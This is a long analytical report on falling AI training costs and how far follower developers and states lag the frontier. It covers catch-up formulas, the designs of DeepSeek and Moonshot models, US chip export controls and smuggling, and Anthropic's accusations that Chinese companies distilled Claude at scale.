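Broad capability indexes don't show the same break. METR's tentative explanation, reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Pretraining loss can also miss large capability gains. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) notes that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

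Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* measured this effect in 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equal pretraining loss, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 6.9 points for each year between releases. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of their progress came without any improvement in loss. This is encouraging for a state that can do post-training but can't afford new pretraining, though some of the gain may require longer answers and more post-training compute.

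### Several-fold a year, within wide limits

There is fairly strong evidence that the training compute needed for a given capability has recently fallen several-fold a year. It comes from statistical models, records at fixed capability levels and comparisons of individual models. Nanochat is an exception, but at a very low level of capability. The exact rate is much less certain. The main central estimates range from threefold to nearly 60-fold a year, and the biases Shah identified make agreement between estimates based on similar benchmark data weaker evidence than it appears. OpenAI's loss figures suggest that pretraining may be improving faster in 2026, but they aren't enough to establish the rate.

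The difference matters for a state's plans. If a chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, as assumed earlier, a model that takes 10^26 operations needs about 39,000 chips for a month. After two years at a catch-up rate of three, a developer could match it in the same time with about 4,300 chips, which would still be a major national project. At a rate of 20, it would need fewer than 100.

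## Does cheaper training help followers more than leaders?

More efficient training benefits both followers and leaders. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates the benefit into two effects. The access effect lets more developers reach a given level of performance, because reaching it costs less. The performance effect lets every developer get better performance for the same money. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker et al., 2020) had drawn the same distinction for methods that reduce the amount of training data needed.

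### Why the gap can stay the same

Training a program to recognise photographs with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. By 2021 a school could have afforded to train one, which illustrates the access effect. A company that still had $1,000 to spend could train a better program than the 2017 one, which illustrates the performance effect. Pilz and colleagues conclude that if everyone can use the improvement behind both effects, the largest spenders will keep reaching new capabilities first while older capabilities spread.

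Ho and colleagues found a slope of 0.168 between capability and the natural logarithm of training compute. If two developers have the same methods, the one with a tenth of the compute is still 0.168 × ln 10, or 0.39 points, behind, however fast the methods improve. The frontier gained 0.55 points a year in their data, so that gap is about eight months of progress.

Followers can catch up completely on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so spending more now improves them very little. But in fields where AI systems compete directly, such as trading, Pilz and colleagues expect that a small advantage in performance could bring most of the rewards. They add that the largest developers have increased their spending faster than others and may have secret methods, both of which widen the gap.

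### How long a follower stays behind

The lag in time, unlike the gap in points, does depend on how fast methods improve. Let *k* be the follower's compute deficit, *g* the factor by which the leaders' training compute grows each year, and *r* the catch-up rate. Suppose a leader reaches some capability with *F* operations. After *L* years, the least compute needed for that capability has fallen to *F*/*r*^*L*. The leaders' compute has grown to *Fg*^*L*, and the follower has 1/*k* of that. The follower can reach the capability once

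*Fg*^*L*/*k* = *F*/*r*^*L*

which rearranges to

*L* = ln *k* / ln(*rg*)

The training compute of notable models has grown about fourfold a year, according to an estimate cited in Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. With *g* = 4 and three of the catch-up rates from the previous section, the formula gives these lags:

| Compute deficit | *r* = 3 | *r* = 6 | *r* = 20 |
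|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 5 months | 4 months | 3 months |
| 10-fold | 11 months | 9 months | 6 months |
| 100-fold | 22 months | 17 months | 13 months |
| 1,000-fold | 2.8 years | 2.2 years | 1.6 years |

For example, suppose a leader trains a model with 10^26 operations when a follower can use only 10^25. At a catch-up rate of six, matching that model's capability nine months later takes 2.7 × 10^25 operations, and the follower's compute has grown to that amount by then.

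A state's lag grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the leaders' compute and its own, so a state with a thousandth of the leaders' compute is only three times as far behind as one with a tenth. Small states therefore look closer to the leaders when measured by lag than by number of chips. But two or three years is a long time in this field, and the state has to quadruple its compute every year just to keep the lag from growing.

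A state with a fixed budget would fall further behind. Pilz and colleagues report that the computing power a dollar buys has doubled about every two years, so a fixed budget buys about 1.4 times as much compute each year as the year before, while the leaders' compute grows fourfold. If the state starts with a tenfold deficit and *r* is six, its lag grows by about four months a year, from nine months to 13 after one year and 17 after two. The access effect would be as strong as ever, because the state's own models would keep getting much better. More compute and better methods together are worth an 8.5-fold increase in compute every year.

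### When the formula is wrong

The formula assumes that the follower can use the most efficient known methods as soon as they exist, that these methods save as much at small scales as at large ones, and that all the rates are steady. It also counts the lag from when the leader finishes training. Measured lags start at the leader's release, so they will be shorter than the formula predicts if the leader holds its model back for longer than the follower does.

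Rearranging the formula gives *k* = (*rg*)^*L*, the deficit that would explain an observed lag *L*. A four-month lag, the recent average for open-weight models, corresponds to a roughly two- to fourfold deficit, depending on *r*. If a developer has a tenfold deficit and is only four months behind, something else must be helping it. It might have tuned its models to public tests or put a larger share of its compute into final training runs than the leaders do.

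DeepSeek might also have reproduced a breakthrough quickly. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI's o1 took ten times as much compute to train as DeepSeek-R1. Yet R1 lagged o1-preview by only 130 days, while the formula predicts six to 11 months. A steady catch-up rate would have to be about 160 to explain this. More plausibly, both models got a large one-off improvement from learning to reason through reinforcement learning, a method DeepSeek worked out within months.

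Distillation can also shorten the lag, although the higher estimates of *r* already include it. One estimate of *r* for pretraining alone is three. With that value, if distillation separately cuts the compute a follower needs by a factor of four, a tenfold deficit shrinks to 2.5-fold and the lag falls from 11 months to four.

### How much of the frontier's progress came from compute

The formula treats compute and methods as interchangeable, but they may matter to different degrees at the frontier and below it. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. For each model they had an estimate of its training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test that covers many academic subjects. They fitted the equation

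ln(*y*/(1 − *y*)) = β₀ + β log *c* + δ + ν + ε

Here *y* is the score after a correction for guessing, and *c* is the training compute. The term δ is the same for all models from the same period, so it measures progress that developers share. The term ν is the same for all of one developer's models and measures what the paper calls the developer's "secret sauce". The term ε is the remainder for each individual model. The paper found that ten times as much compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.2, which would raise a score of 50% to 69%.

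At the frontier, they attribute 80 to 90% of performance to compute. They compare Llama 2 70B, the best model in their data for the first period, with GPT-4.5, the best in the last. The score rose from 30% to 85%, while estimated training compute rose about 5,000-fold. Shared progress in methods over the same period was equivalent to only a 7.5-fold increase in compute. The extra compute alone would have been enough to explain the whole improvement, and GPT-4.5 got less from its compute than OpenAI's other models did.

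By contrast, the compute needed to reach a fixed, low level of performance fell sharply. In January 2023, the smallest model from a major developer to score 15% had taken about 10^23.1 operations to train. A later one took 10^21.4, a 50-fold reduction. Including small developers, the reduction is close to 8,000-fold. Shared methods and company-specific ones contributed about equally to the 50-fold reduction. So a follower could reach old capabilities with far less compute, while the best models still needed enormous amounts of it.

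Both numbers need some caution. Nvidia made the later model, Minitron 4B, by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and retraining what was left. The 10^21.4 operations appear to cover only the retraining, so the 50-fold saving partly reflects the use of an existing model. Microsoft, a very close second to Nvidia as the most efficient developer in the data, trained its small models partly on text generated by OpenAI's models. A state could save compute in the same ways, but only after somebody else had trained the larger model.

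The figure for the frontier has a bigger weakness. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was much stronger than Llama 2 70B, so the real frontier's compute must have grown by much less than 5,000-fold. The compute figure for GPT-4.5 is an outside estimate that Mertens and colleagues consider very uncertain, but compute remained the main factor when they left such estimates out. They also excluded reasoning models. Adding ten of these made frontier progress less dependent on compute, though compute was still the largest factor.

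### Methods that work best at large scale

If a method saves more compute in large training runs than in small ones, leaders gain more from it than followers do. Gundlach and colleagues looked for such methods by trying to explain an earlier estimate that pretraining became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern features from a small language model one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed. Together, the features reduced compute by less than a factor of ten. Other improvements from the literature contributed less than another factor of ten, so the total efficiency gain for small models was less than a factor of 100.

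They found most of the missing savings by training models of several sizes. At a fairly poor level of performance, a modern Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM, a design researchers often used for language before the Transformer. At a better level, it needed 29 times less. Extending the trend to the compute developers used in 2017 gave a factor of about 77, and the advantage kept growing after that.

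On this extrapolation, all the improvements studied had together made training 3,360 times as efficient by 2023 as it was with an LSTM. The switch to the Transformer accounted for a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and training data for a further factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. A small developer would have gained much less from both.

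The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model, so the results have to be extrapolated a long way. There is also some evidence of large savings that don't depend on a new design. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* points out that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, used roughly a tenth of the compute of two model families from 2023 to reach the same scores on a test of common-sense reasoning. No algorithm in DeepMind's paper obviously explains the difference, but better training data could, and such data would also help small developers.

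How much scale matters to a follower depends on its compute deficit. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a made-up example of a method that saves a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 operations and 4 in a run of 10^25. If the saving rises smoothly in between, each tenfold reduction in compute lowers it by a factor of 1.3. A follower with a tenfold deficit would then have an effective deficit of 13, which adds only about a month to its lag at a catch-up rate of six. A state with a thousandth of the leaders' compute would have an effective deficit of about 2,200, which adds three months. Several such methods at once would add more.

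A follower that trains with 10^25 operations today matches a scale that only a few leaders could afford in 2022, so it can use almost all of the Transformer's advantage. Gundlach's results are therefore more discouraging for a university or a small state than for a large company with a tenfold compute deficit.

### Anthropic's disclosure

The strongest evidence on the other side is Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 Claude models were trained with no more than 10^26 operations. According to backslashN, that figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. Some of these models advanced the frontier, and many used considerably fewer operations. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms had been the main source of growth in models' capabilities in recent years.

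Kaplan went further, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. He said that as AI makes research more productive, a company might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in a single run. He still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

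Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, although it can't see their data. Outsiders may therefore not have overestimated the compute used by other leading companies. Anthropic also wants governments to rely less on compute thresholds, so the disclosure supports a policy it favours. But McCandlish acknowledged that publishing the information would help competitors, which makes the disclosure more credible.

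These statements can fit with the results of Mertens and colleagues because compute's share of progress depends on how much compute developers have added. If better methods multiply the value of each operation, one can divide progress between compute and methods by comparing the logarithms of their growth. With a 5,000-fold increase in compute and a 7.5-fold improvement in methods, compute accounts for ln 5,000 / (ln 5,000 + ln 7.5), or 81%, of progress. If a company increases its training compute by only half in a year while its methods become ten times as efficient, the same formula gives compute a share of 15%.

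The two sources also measure different things. Kaplan's limit of 10^26 applies to one training run, but finding the methods that make such a run possible takes many experiments. Epoch AI estimates that most of the compute at AI companies goes into experiments. A company with ten times as many chips can test more ideas at larger scales and so find better algorithms, even if its final run is no bigger than a follower's.

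### If methods stay secret, and if they leak

Whether a follower can learn the leaders' methods matters a great deal. If its own methods are *m* times less efficient than the best ones, its total disadvantage is *km* and its lag is ln(*km*)/ln(*rg*). With a tenfold compute deficit, *m* = 3 and *r* = 6, the lag is 13 months. Learning the leaders' methods would cut the lag to nine months, all of it due to the shortage of chips.

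If the compute deficit is only twofold, the same knowledge would cut the lag from seven months to less than three. A twofold deficit is closer to what Kaplan's disclosure suggests for single training runs. By the estimate used earlier, pretraining a successor to Kimi K3 would take 2.8 × 10^25 operations, more than a quarter of Anthropic's 10^26. A developer that can carry out such a run and still trails by a year probably lacks methods, data or post-training compute more than chips for pretraining.

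A leak of the methods would therefore most help a state that already has a lot of compute. If the methods stay secret, the same state could acquire 40,000 chips, enough for a run of 10^26 operations in about a month, and still produce a model well short of the frontier. Its chip count would then overstate its chances of catching up, though after a leak it could understate them.

Companies clearly think their methods are worth protecting. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic studying the pace of its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company explained that it wanted to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

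### Can a follower make up for a tenfold deficit?

Epoch AI considered three ways for a company with a tenth of the leaders' compute to make up the difference. The company could find new methods faster than the leaders, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the outputs of their models. Any of these would narrow the gap only if it helped the follower more than it helped the leaders.

A shortage of chips may encourage researchers to try risky ideas for saving compute, whereas a leader might not want to risk an enormous training run on an unproven idea. DeepSeek has invented several efficient methods that others now use. But Epoch AI doubts that followers innovate faster overall. Leaders can run more experiments and pay better. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. OpenAI and Google also developed many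 of the most important ideas, including modern Transformer-based language models and reasoning models.

Followers can copy an advance quickly. Within seven months of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, a small academic team had built a similar program called RoseTTAFold, though DeepMind had published only a rough description of its method. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on the main accuracy measure, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and took perhaps half as much compute. Several companies likewise built reasoning models within months of o1.

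However, leaders also copy, especially from followers that publish their methods. Even a follower that learned a new method on the day a model was released would need perhaps three months to train its own model, and the leaders would use those months to improve. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. They could skip most of those experiments if copying gave them everything they needed.

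Of the three routes, training on the leaders' outputs favors followers the most, because a leader has no stronger model to learn from. But if a follower has a tenth of a leader's compute, a several-fold saving closes only part of the gap. Epoch AI concludes that companies this short of compute "probably can't fully make up" for the disadvantage at the frontier, although a big enough breakthrough in algorithms could change that.

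Epoch AI reached this conclusion eight months before Kaplan's disclosure. The disclosure strengthens the case for algorithms but doesn't clearly favour followers, because Anthropic has a lot of compute as well as efficient methods. Epoch AI's conclusion would be more doubtful if followers had shown that they could find equally good methods with a tenth of the experiments.

### When AI speeds up the leaders' research

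AI models could give leaders a new advantage by doing part of the research. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the rate of the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

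METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Other ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4.

For AI progress to have doubled in speed, researchers must be working much more than twice as fast. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that part of the progress comes from growth in training compute, which has not sped up, so better methods must arrive perhaps 2.5 to three times as fast. Finding them takes both experiments and labour. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, and Cotra estimates that researchers would need to work four to nine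 times as fast. Good ideas also become harder to find as the easy ones are used up, which brings Cotra's estimate for today to about ten. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the removed evidence.

Anthropic's acceleration may instead be the delayed result of a change in training. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast that year, when it introduced reasoning models. AI agents were not yet good enough to explain that. Anthropic's acceleration came a year later and looks similar. If it had the same cause, other developers could get the same boost by doing more reinforcement learning, and Anthropic's pace wouldn't show that leaders are pulling away for good. METR agrees that factors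 other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. Outsiders can't judge METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration since then, because Anthropic removed them from the report.

If AI does double the leaders' speed and a follower gets no such help, the follower's measured lag will not grow at first. A follower six months behind when the leaders speed up would spend the next six months reaching capabilities that the leaders reached at the old speed. Its measured lag would therefore stay at six months, even though the gap in capability would double over that time. After that, the lag would grow by six months every year, reaching nine months one year after the speed-up and 15 months after two.

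In reality, followers also get help from AI. They can run Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out within about two months of the closed model it matched, or buy access to a closed model if its provider will sell to them. In Cotra's simple model, assistants that make researchers work four times as fast double the rate at which they find better methods, while those that make them work ten times as fast only roughly triple it. Weaker assistants may therefore provide much of the benefit of stronger ones.

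The leaders still have better AI assistants. In November 2026, Anthropic was using an unreleased model that scored 186.3 on its index, compared with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, its best public model. Followers can't use or distil an unreleased model. They also have fewer chips for running assistants and testing their suggestions. Epoch AI expects this to matter more in the next few years, and warns that it could widen the gap in capability even if the gap in compute stays the same.

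Anthropic has argued that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped Chinese companies from getting around export controls and distilling American models. Anthropic would gain commercially from both measures. With *r* = 6 and *g* = 4, a 12-month lag corresponds to a 24-fold disadvantage, and a 24-month lag to a 576-fold one. A tenfold shortage of chips would be too small to produce either lag. The leaders would also need to have much better methods and keep them secret, or their rivals would have to lose far more of their computing power.

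## How did Chinese laboratories stay within months of the frontier under export controls?

The US government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The first rules covered chips that combined fast computing with fast links to other chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with the H800, which computes about as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. In October 2023 the government banned that chip too. Since then, Chinese companies have had to build their best models with chips they already had, weaker chips, machines rented abroad or smuggled hardware.

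### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 after training it on its own cluster of 2,048 H800 chips. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a total of 2.788 million chip-hours, of which pretraining took 2.664 million and post-training only 5,000. DeepSeek calculated a cost of $5.576 million by assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

This figure became famous a month later, when R1 came out and people compared V3's cost with the billions that American companies were spending. But it covers only V3's final training run. DeepSeek says the figure leaves out earlier research and experiments with designs, algorithms and data. It also leaves out salaries and the reinforcement learning that turned V3's base model into R1.

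The reported chip-hours are believable. V3's pretraining took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, by the rule of six operations per active weight per token. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses standard formulas to estimate 2.9 × 10^24 operations and 2.5 million chip-hours, and concludes that V3 follows the same scaling laws as other models.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million chip-hours to train, 11 times as many as V3, though it is no better according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). Llama also uses 11 times as many weights for each token, all 405 billion of its own compared with 37 billion of V3's 671 billion. Both companies trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so V3's smaller number of active weights accounts for nearly all of the saving.

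Adding R1's reasoning ability took much less computing. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the reinforcement learning used 512 H800s, so the 101,000 chip-hours for R1-Zero amount to about eight days. The tenfold difference in training compute between R1 and OpenAI's o1 is less certain, because Epoch AI guessed 4 × 10^25 operations for o1 by assuming that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and needed little compute after that.

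### DeepSeek V4, Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

The US had loosened its export controls slightly by the time DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026. In January the government began reviewing sales of Nvidia's H200 to Chinese companies case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. Nvidia's newer and faster Blackwell chips remained off limits, as a government memo confirmed in May.

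| Model | Released | Active weights | Total weights | Pretraining text | Pretraining operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 671 billion | 14.8 trillion tokens | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 49 billion | 1.6 trillion | 33 trillion tokens | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 104 billion | 2.8 trillion | not disclosed | 2.8 × 10^25, assuming 45 trillion tokens |

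In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro, the larger of its two V4 models, trails the best closed models in reasoning by three to six months. US government testers estimate that it trails by eight months overall. Training V4-Pro took about three times as many operations as training V3. If the leaders' training compute grew fourfold a year, it rose more than sixfold in the 16 months between V3 and V4-Pro, so DeepSeek probably fell further behind in compute.

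When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, it acknowledged that the model still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. K3.1 Pro followed on 23 October, with more post-training on the same base, and matched a closed model less than two months old. Moonshot hasn't disclosed which chips it used for K3's main pretraining run, how many it used, or how much text the model was trained on. The table's figure of 45 trillion tokens is therefore an assumption, borrowed from Inkling.

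### Designs that save computing and memory

DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design reduces the work for each token. In an ordinary model, every token passes through one large block of weights in each layer. V3 replaces most of these blocks with 256 small experts, plus one that is always active. If the vector *u* represents the token, the model gives each expert *i* a score

*sᵢ* = 1/(1 + e^(−*u*·*eᵢ*))

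Here *eᵢ* is a vector learned for that expert. The eight experts with the highest scores process the token, and the layer sums their outputs, weighted in proportion to their scores.

The design wastes computing power if the model sends most tokens to a few experts, because the chips that hold the others sit idle. Developers used to discourage this with an extra penalty in the training loss, which could make the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds a small correction to each expert's score when the model picks the eight experts for each token. After every training step, it lowers the correction for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. The correction affects which experts the model picks, but not how much their outputs count.

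Compressed attention mainly saves memory. To write the next token, a model looks back at all the earlier ones, using numbers called keys and values that it has stored for each. In a model with V3's dimensions, ordinary attention would store 32,768 of these numbers per token in every layer. V3 first multiplies the token's vector *h* by a matrix to get a much shorter vector:

*c* = *W*_down *h*

It stores only *c*, which has 512 numbers, and 64 more that help record the token's position. It can then multiply *c* by two other matrices to get the keys and values. For a text of 128,000 tokens, at two bytes per number, V3's 61 layers need 9 gigabytes instead of 512 gigabytes, which would fill more than six H800s for a single user.

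DeepSeek also worked around the H800's slow links by writing software that has the chips exchange data while they calculate, which hides nearly all of the delay. DeepSeek says it was the first to show, with V3, that an extremely large model can be trained using 8-bit numbers, which chips can process faster than the usual 16-bit ones.

V4 saves more by merging the stored entries of neighbouring tokens. Some layers then look up only the most relevant merged entries. With a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27% of the operations per token and 10% of the stored memory that its predecessor V3.2 needed. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a further step, taken in September, in which several layers share the same stored entries.

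V4-Flash, the smaller V4 model, gives an idea of the combined effect of these improvements. It has 13 billion active weights and was trained on 32 trillion tokens, which took about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, a quarter fewer than V3. Its base model still beat V3.2's base model on most of DeepSeek's internal tests.

For K3, Moonshot developed its own form of attention, Kimi Delta Attention. It keeps a fixed-size summary of the text and updates it with every token, so its memory use doesn't grow as the text gets longer. Another change, Attention Residuals, lets each layer draw selectively on the results of earlier layers, whereas an ordinary model adds them all together. K3 also uses a smaller share of its experts for each token than V3 does.

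Moonshot's claimed 2.5-fold efficiency gain over K2 includes better data and training recipes as well as these designs. K2 came out in July 2025, so the gain took a year, which is slightly below the threefold annual rate that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 for pretraining. Good engineering may have stopped Moonshot from falling further behind, but the leading labs were presumably improving their methods too, and a gain of this size wouldn't make up for a large shortage of chips.

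### Chips from old stock, smugglers and foreign data centres

DeepSeek's chief executive has said that money was never the company's problem, but that bans on chip shipments were. Yet V3 and R1 ran on H800s, which Chinese companies could buy legally until October 2023. Because H800s were almost the best American chips of the time, the two models provide little evidence of what a company could do without such chips.

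The evidence for later models comes mostly from American officials. One senior official said in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips. Just Security describes Chinese laboratories that rented American chips through foreign cloud companies or physically carried their training data to computing clusters in Southeast Asia.

In July, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made a similar accusation against Moonshot. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, and had used more of them in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Ferreira (2026), in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, adds that this would have got around Chinese import controls as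 well as American export controls. Stan (2026), in *White House*, reports that Nvidia's chief executive disagrees with the White House.

Tencent's technology news service guessed that Moonshot had several thousand chips equivalent to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H800, but no large installation of Blackwells. If K3's pretraining took 2.8 × 10^25 operations, 5,000 H800s working as fast as DeepSeek's did on V3 would have needed about six months. The same number of newer chips, each running at the 10^15 operations a second assumed earlier, would have needed about two months. Kratsios's claim is therefore plausible, but Moonshot could perhaps have trained K3 without Blackwells.

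There is firmer evidence that Moonshot relied on foreign data centres by the autumn. The company abandoned a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia after a new US rule on remote access in November, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. At that month's rental price, $150 million would have paid for about 2,400 B300s for a year. In July, *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026) had reported that Moonshot wanted more Blackwells for a much larger successor to K3.

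Chinese chips seem to have mattered more for running models than for training them, though companies disclose so little that this is hard to check. *Kimi K3部署能力突破英伟达生态，完成45纳米推理芯片原型设计* (吕, 2026) reports that Moonshot's tests of K3's software included a non-Nvidia chip. Moonshot also released a program that processes prompts about twice as fast on the H20, the weaker chip that Nvidia made for China after the H800 ban. Either kind of chip can serve users, which frees stronger chips for training.

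Moonshot AI had enough chips to train K3, a near-frontier model, but too few to serve everyone who wanted to pay for it. On 19 July, three days after K3's launch, the company stopped accepting new subscribers so that it could keep serving existing ones.

### Published methods and the people who use them

Chinese companies publish many of their methods and build on each other's. Moonshot's K3 combines the company's own attention with a version of DeepSeek's compressed attention. Moonshot first tried this combination in Kimi Linear, which worked best with three layers of Moonshot's attention for every layer of DeepSeek's (*Does the Mixer Matter?*, 2026).

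DeepSeek in turn adopted techniques from other laboratories and researchers. It trained V4 with Muon, a way of adjusting a model's weights that the American researcher Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024 and Moonshot then adapted to large models. The links between V4's layers improve on a technique from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. DeepSeek also trained specialist models for mathematics, coding and other fields. It then used them as teachers to merge their abilities into one model through on-policy distillation, citing Thinking Machines Lab's work on the method.

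This borrowing saves each company many experiments and helps explain why several Chinese laboratories have stayed close to the frontier at the same time. It explains less about how they kept up with American laboratories, because researchers there can read the same papers.

China's supply of researchers is an advantage, though it loses some of them to the United States. Epoch AI credits DeepSeek with excellent research taste, citing its compressed attention and GRPO, the reinforcement learning method used to train R1. But it finds that the great majority of Chinese AI researchers who move to American institutions stay there, and suspects that higher pay is part of the reason.

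### The accusations of distillation

American companies and officials give more weight to distillation. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

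Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. It says the companies got access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at a time and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers. It also says it identified the companies from IP addresses and other details of the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

The companies allegedly used Claude for different purposes. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning and write out the reasoning behind finished answers. Moonshot collected examples of coding, tool use and computer use, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. MiniMax concentrated on coding. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours.

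Anthropic later attributed another 28.8 million exchanges to operators affiliated with Alibaba, who had used almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June 2026. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, cites these figures in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* but notes that nobody has independently verified them. OpenAI also told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions, and Google reported similar attempts on Gemini.

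Kratsios's accusation in July also covered distillation. He alleged that Moonshot had targeted Claude Fable 5, had an internal platform for distilling American models, and switched between methods of access to avoid detection (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*).

Moonshot AI denies that K3's improvement came from distillation and credits its own new designs. Those designs can't have come from Claude's answers, because a model's answers don't reveal its internal design. But a company can invent its own architecture and still use another company's model in post-training, so distillation may still have contributed to the improvement.

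### What Reuters found in 300 documents

Distillation from American models appears to have spread in China from academic experiments to ordinary industrial use, according to a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). Chinese companies have written software to automate distillation and hired specialists to prepare the data.

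In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had a smaller OpenAI model translate them. They then trained a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. In 2025, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to create training material in languages other than Chinese. In a February 2026 paper, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for coordinating several AI agents, then trained a smaller model on the plans.

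A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction of distillation was being able to reuse the answer to an expensive query. A team pays for a good answer once and can train many models on it.

The documents show that the practice is common, but not how much it contributed to China's best models. The teacher models in these examples were well behind the frontier by 2026, and the student models were mostly small. Reuters also found that government documents encourage distillation in general, especially for manufacturing, but contain no instruction for companies to distil American models.

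US and Chinese officials discussed distillation in Chengdu in July. A US official familiar with the talks told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Two people who know Chinese developers' operations disputed the American view, saying distillation was one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

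### Was distillation the main cause?

Judging by the volume of data, distillation from Claude could have helped MiniMax much more than DeepSeek. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, or about 7,700 per exchange, which Nathan Lambert considers enough to improve a model's post-training meaningfully. At the same length, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have produced 1.2 billion tokens, less than a third of what DeepSeek used to train the small models it distilled from R1. Unless Anthropic missed most of DeepSeek's activity, DeepSeek can't have got much of V4's ability from Claude, though it may have taken more from other models.

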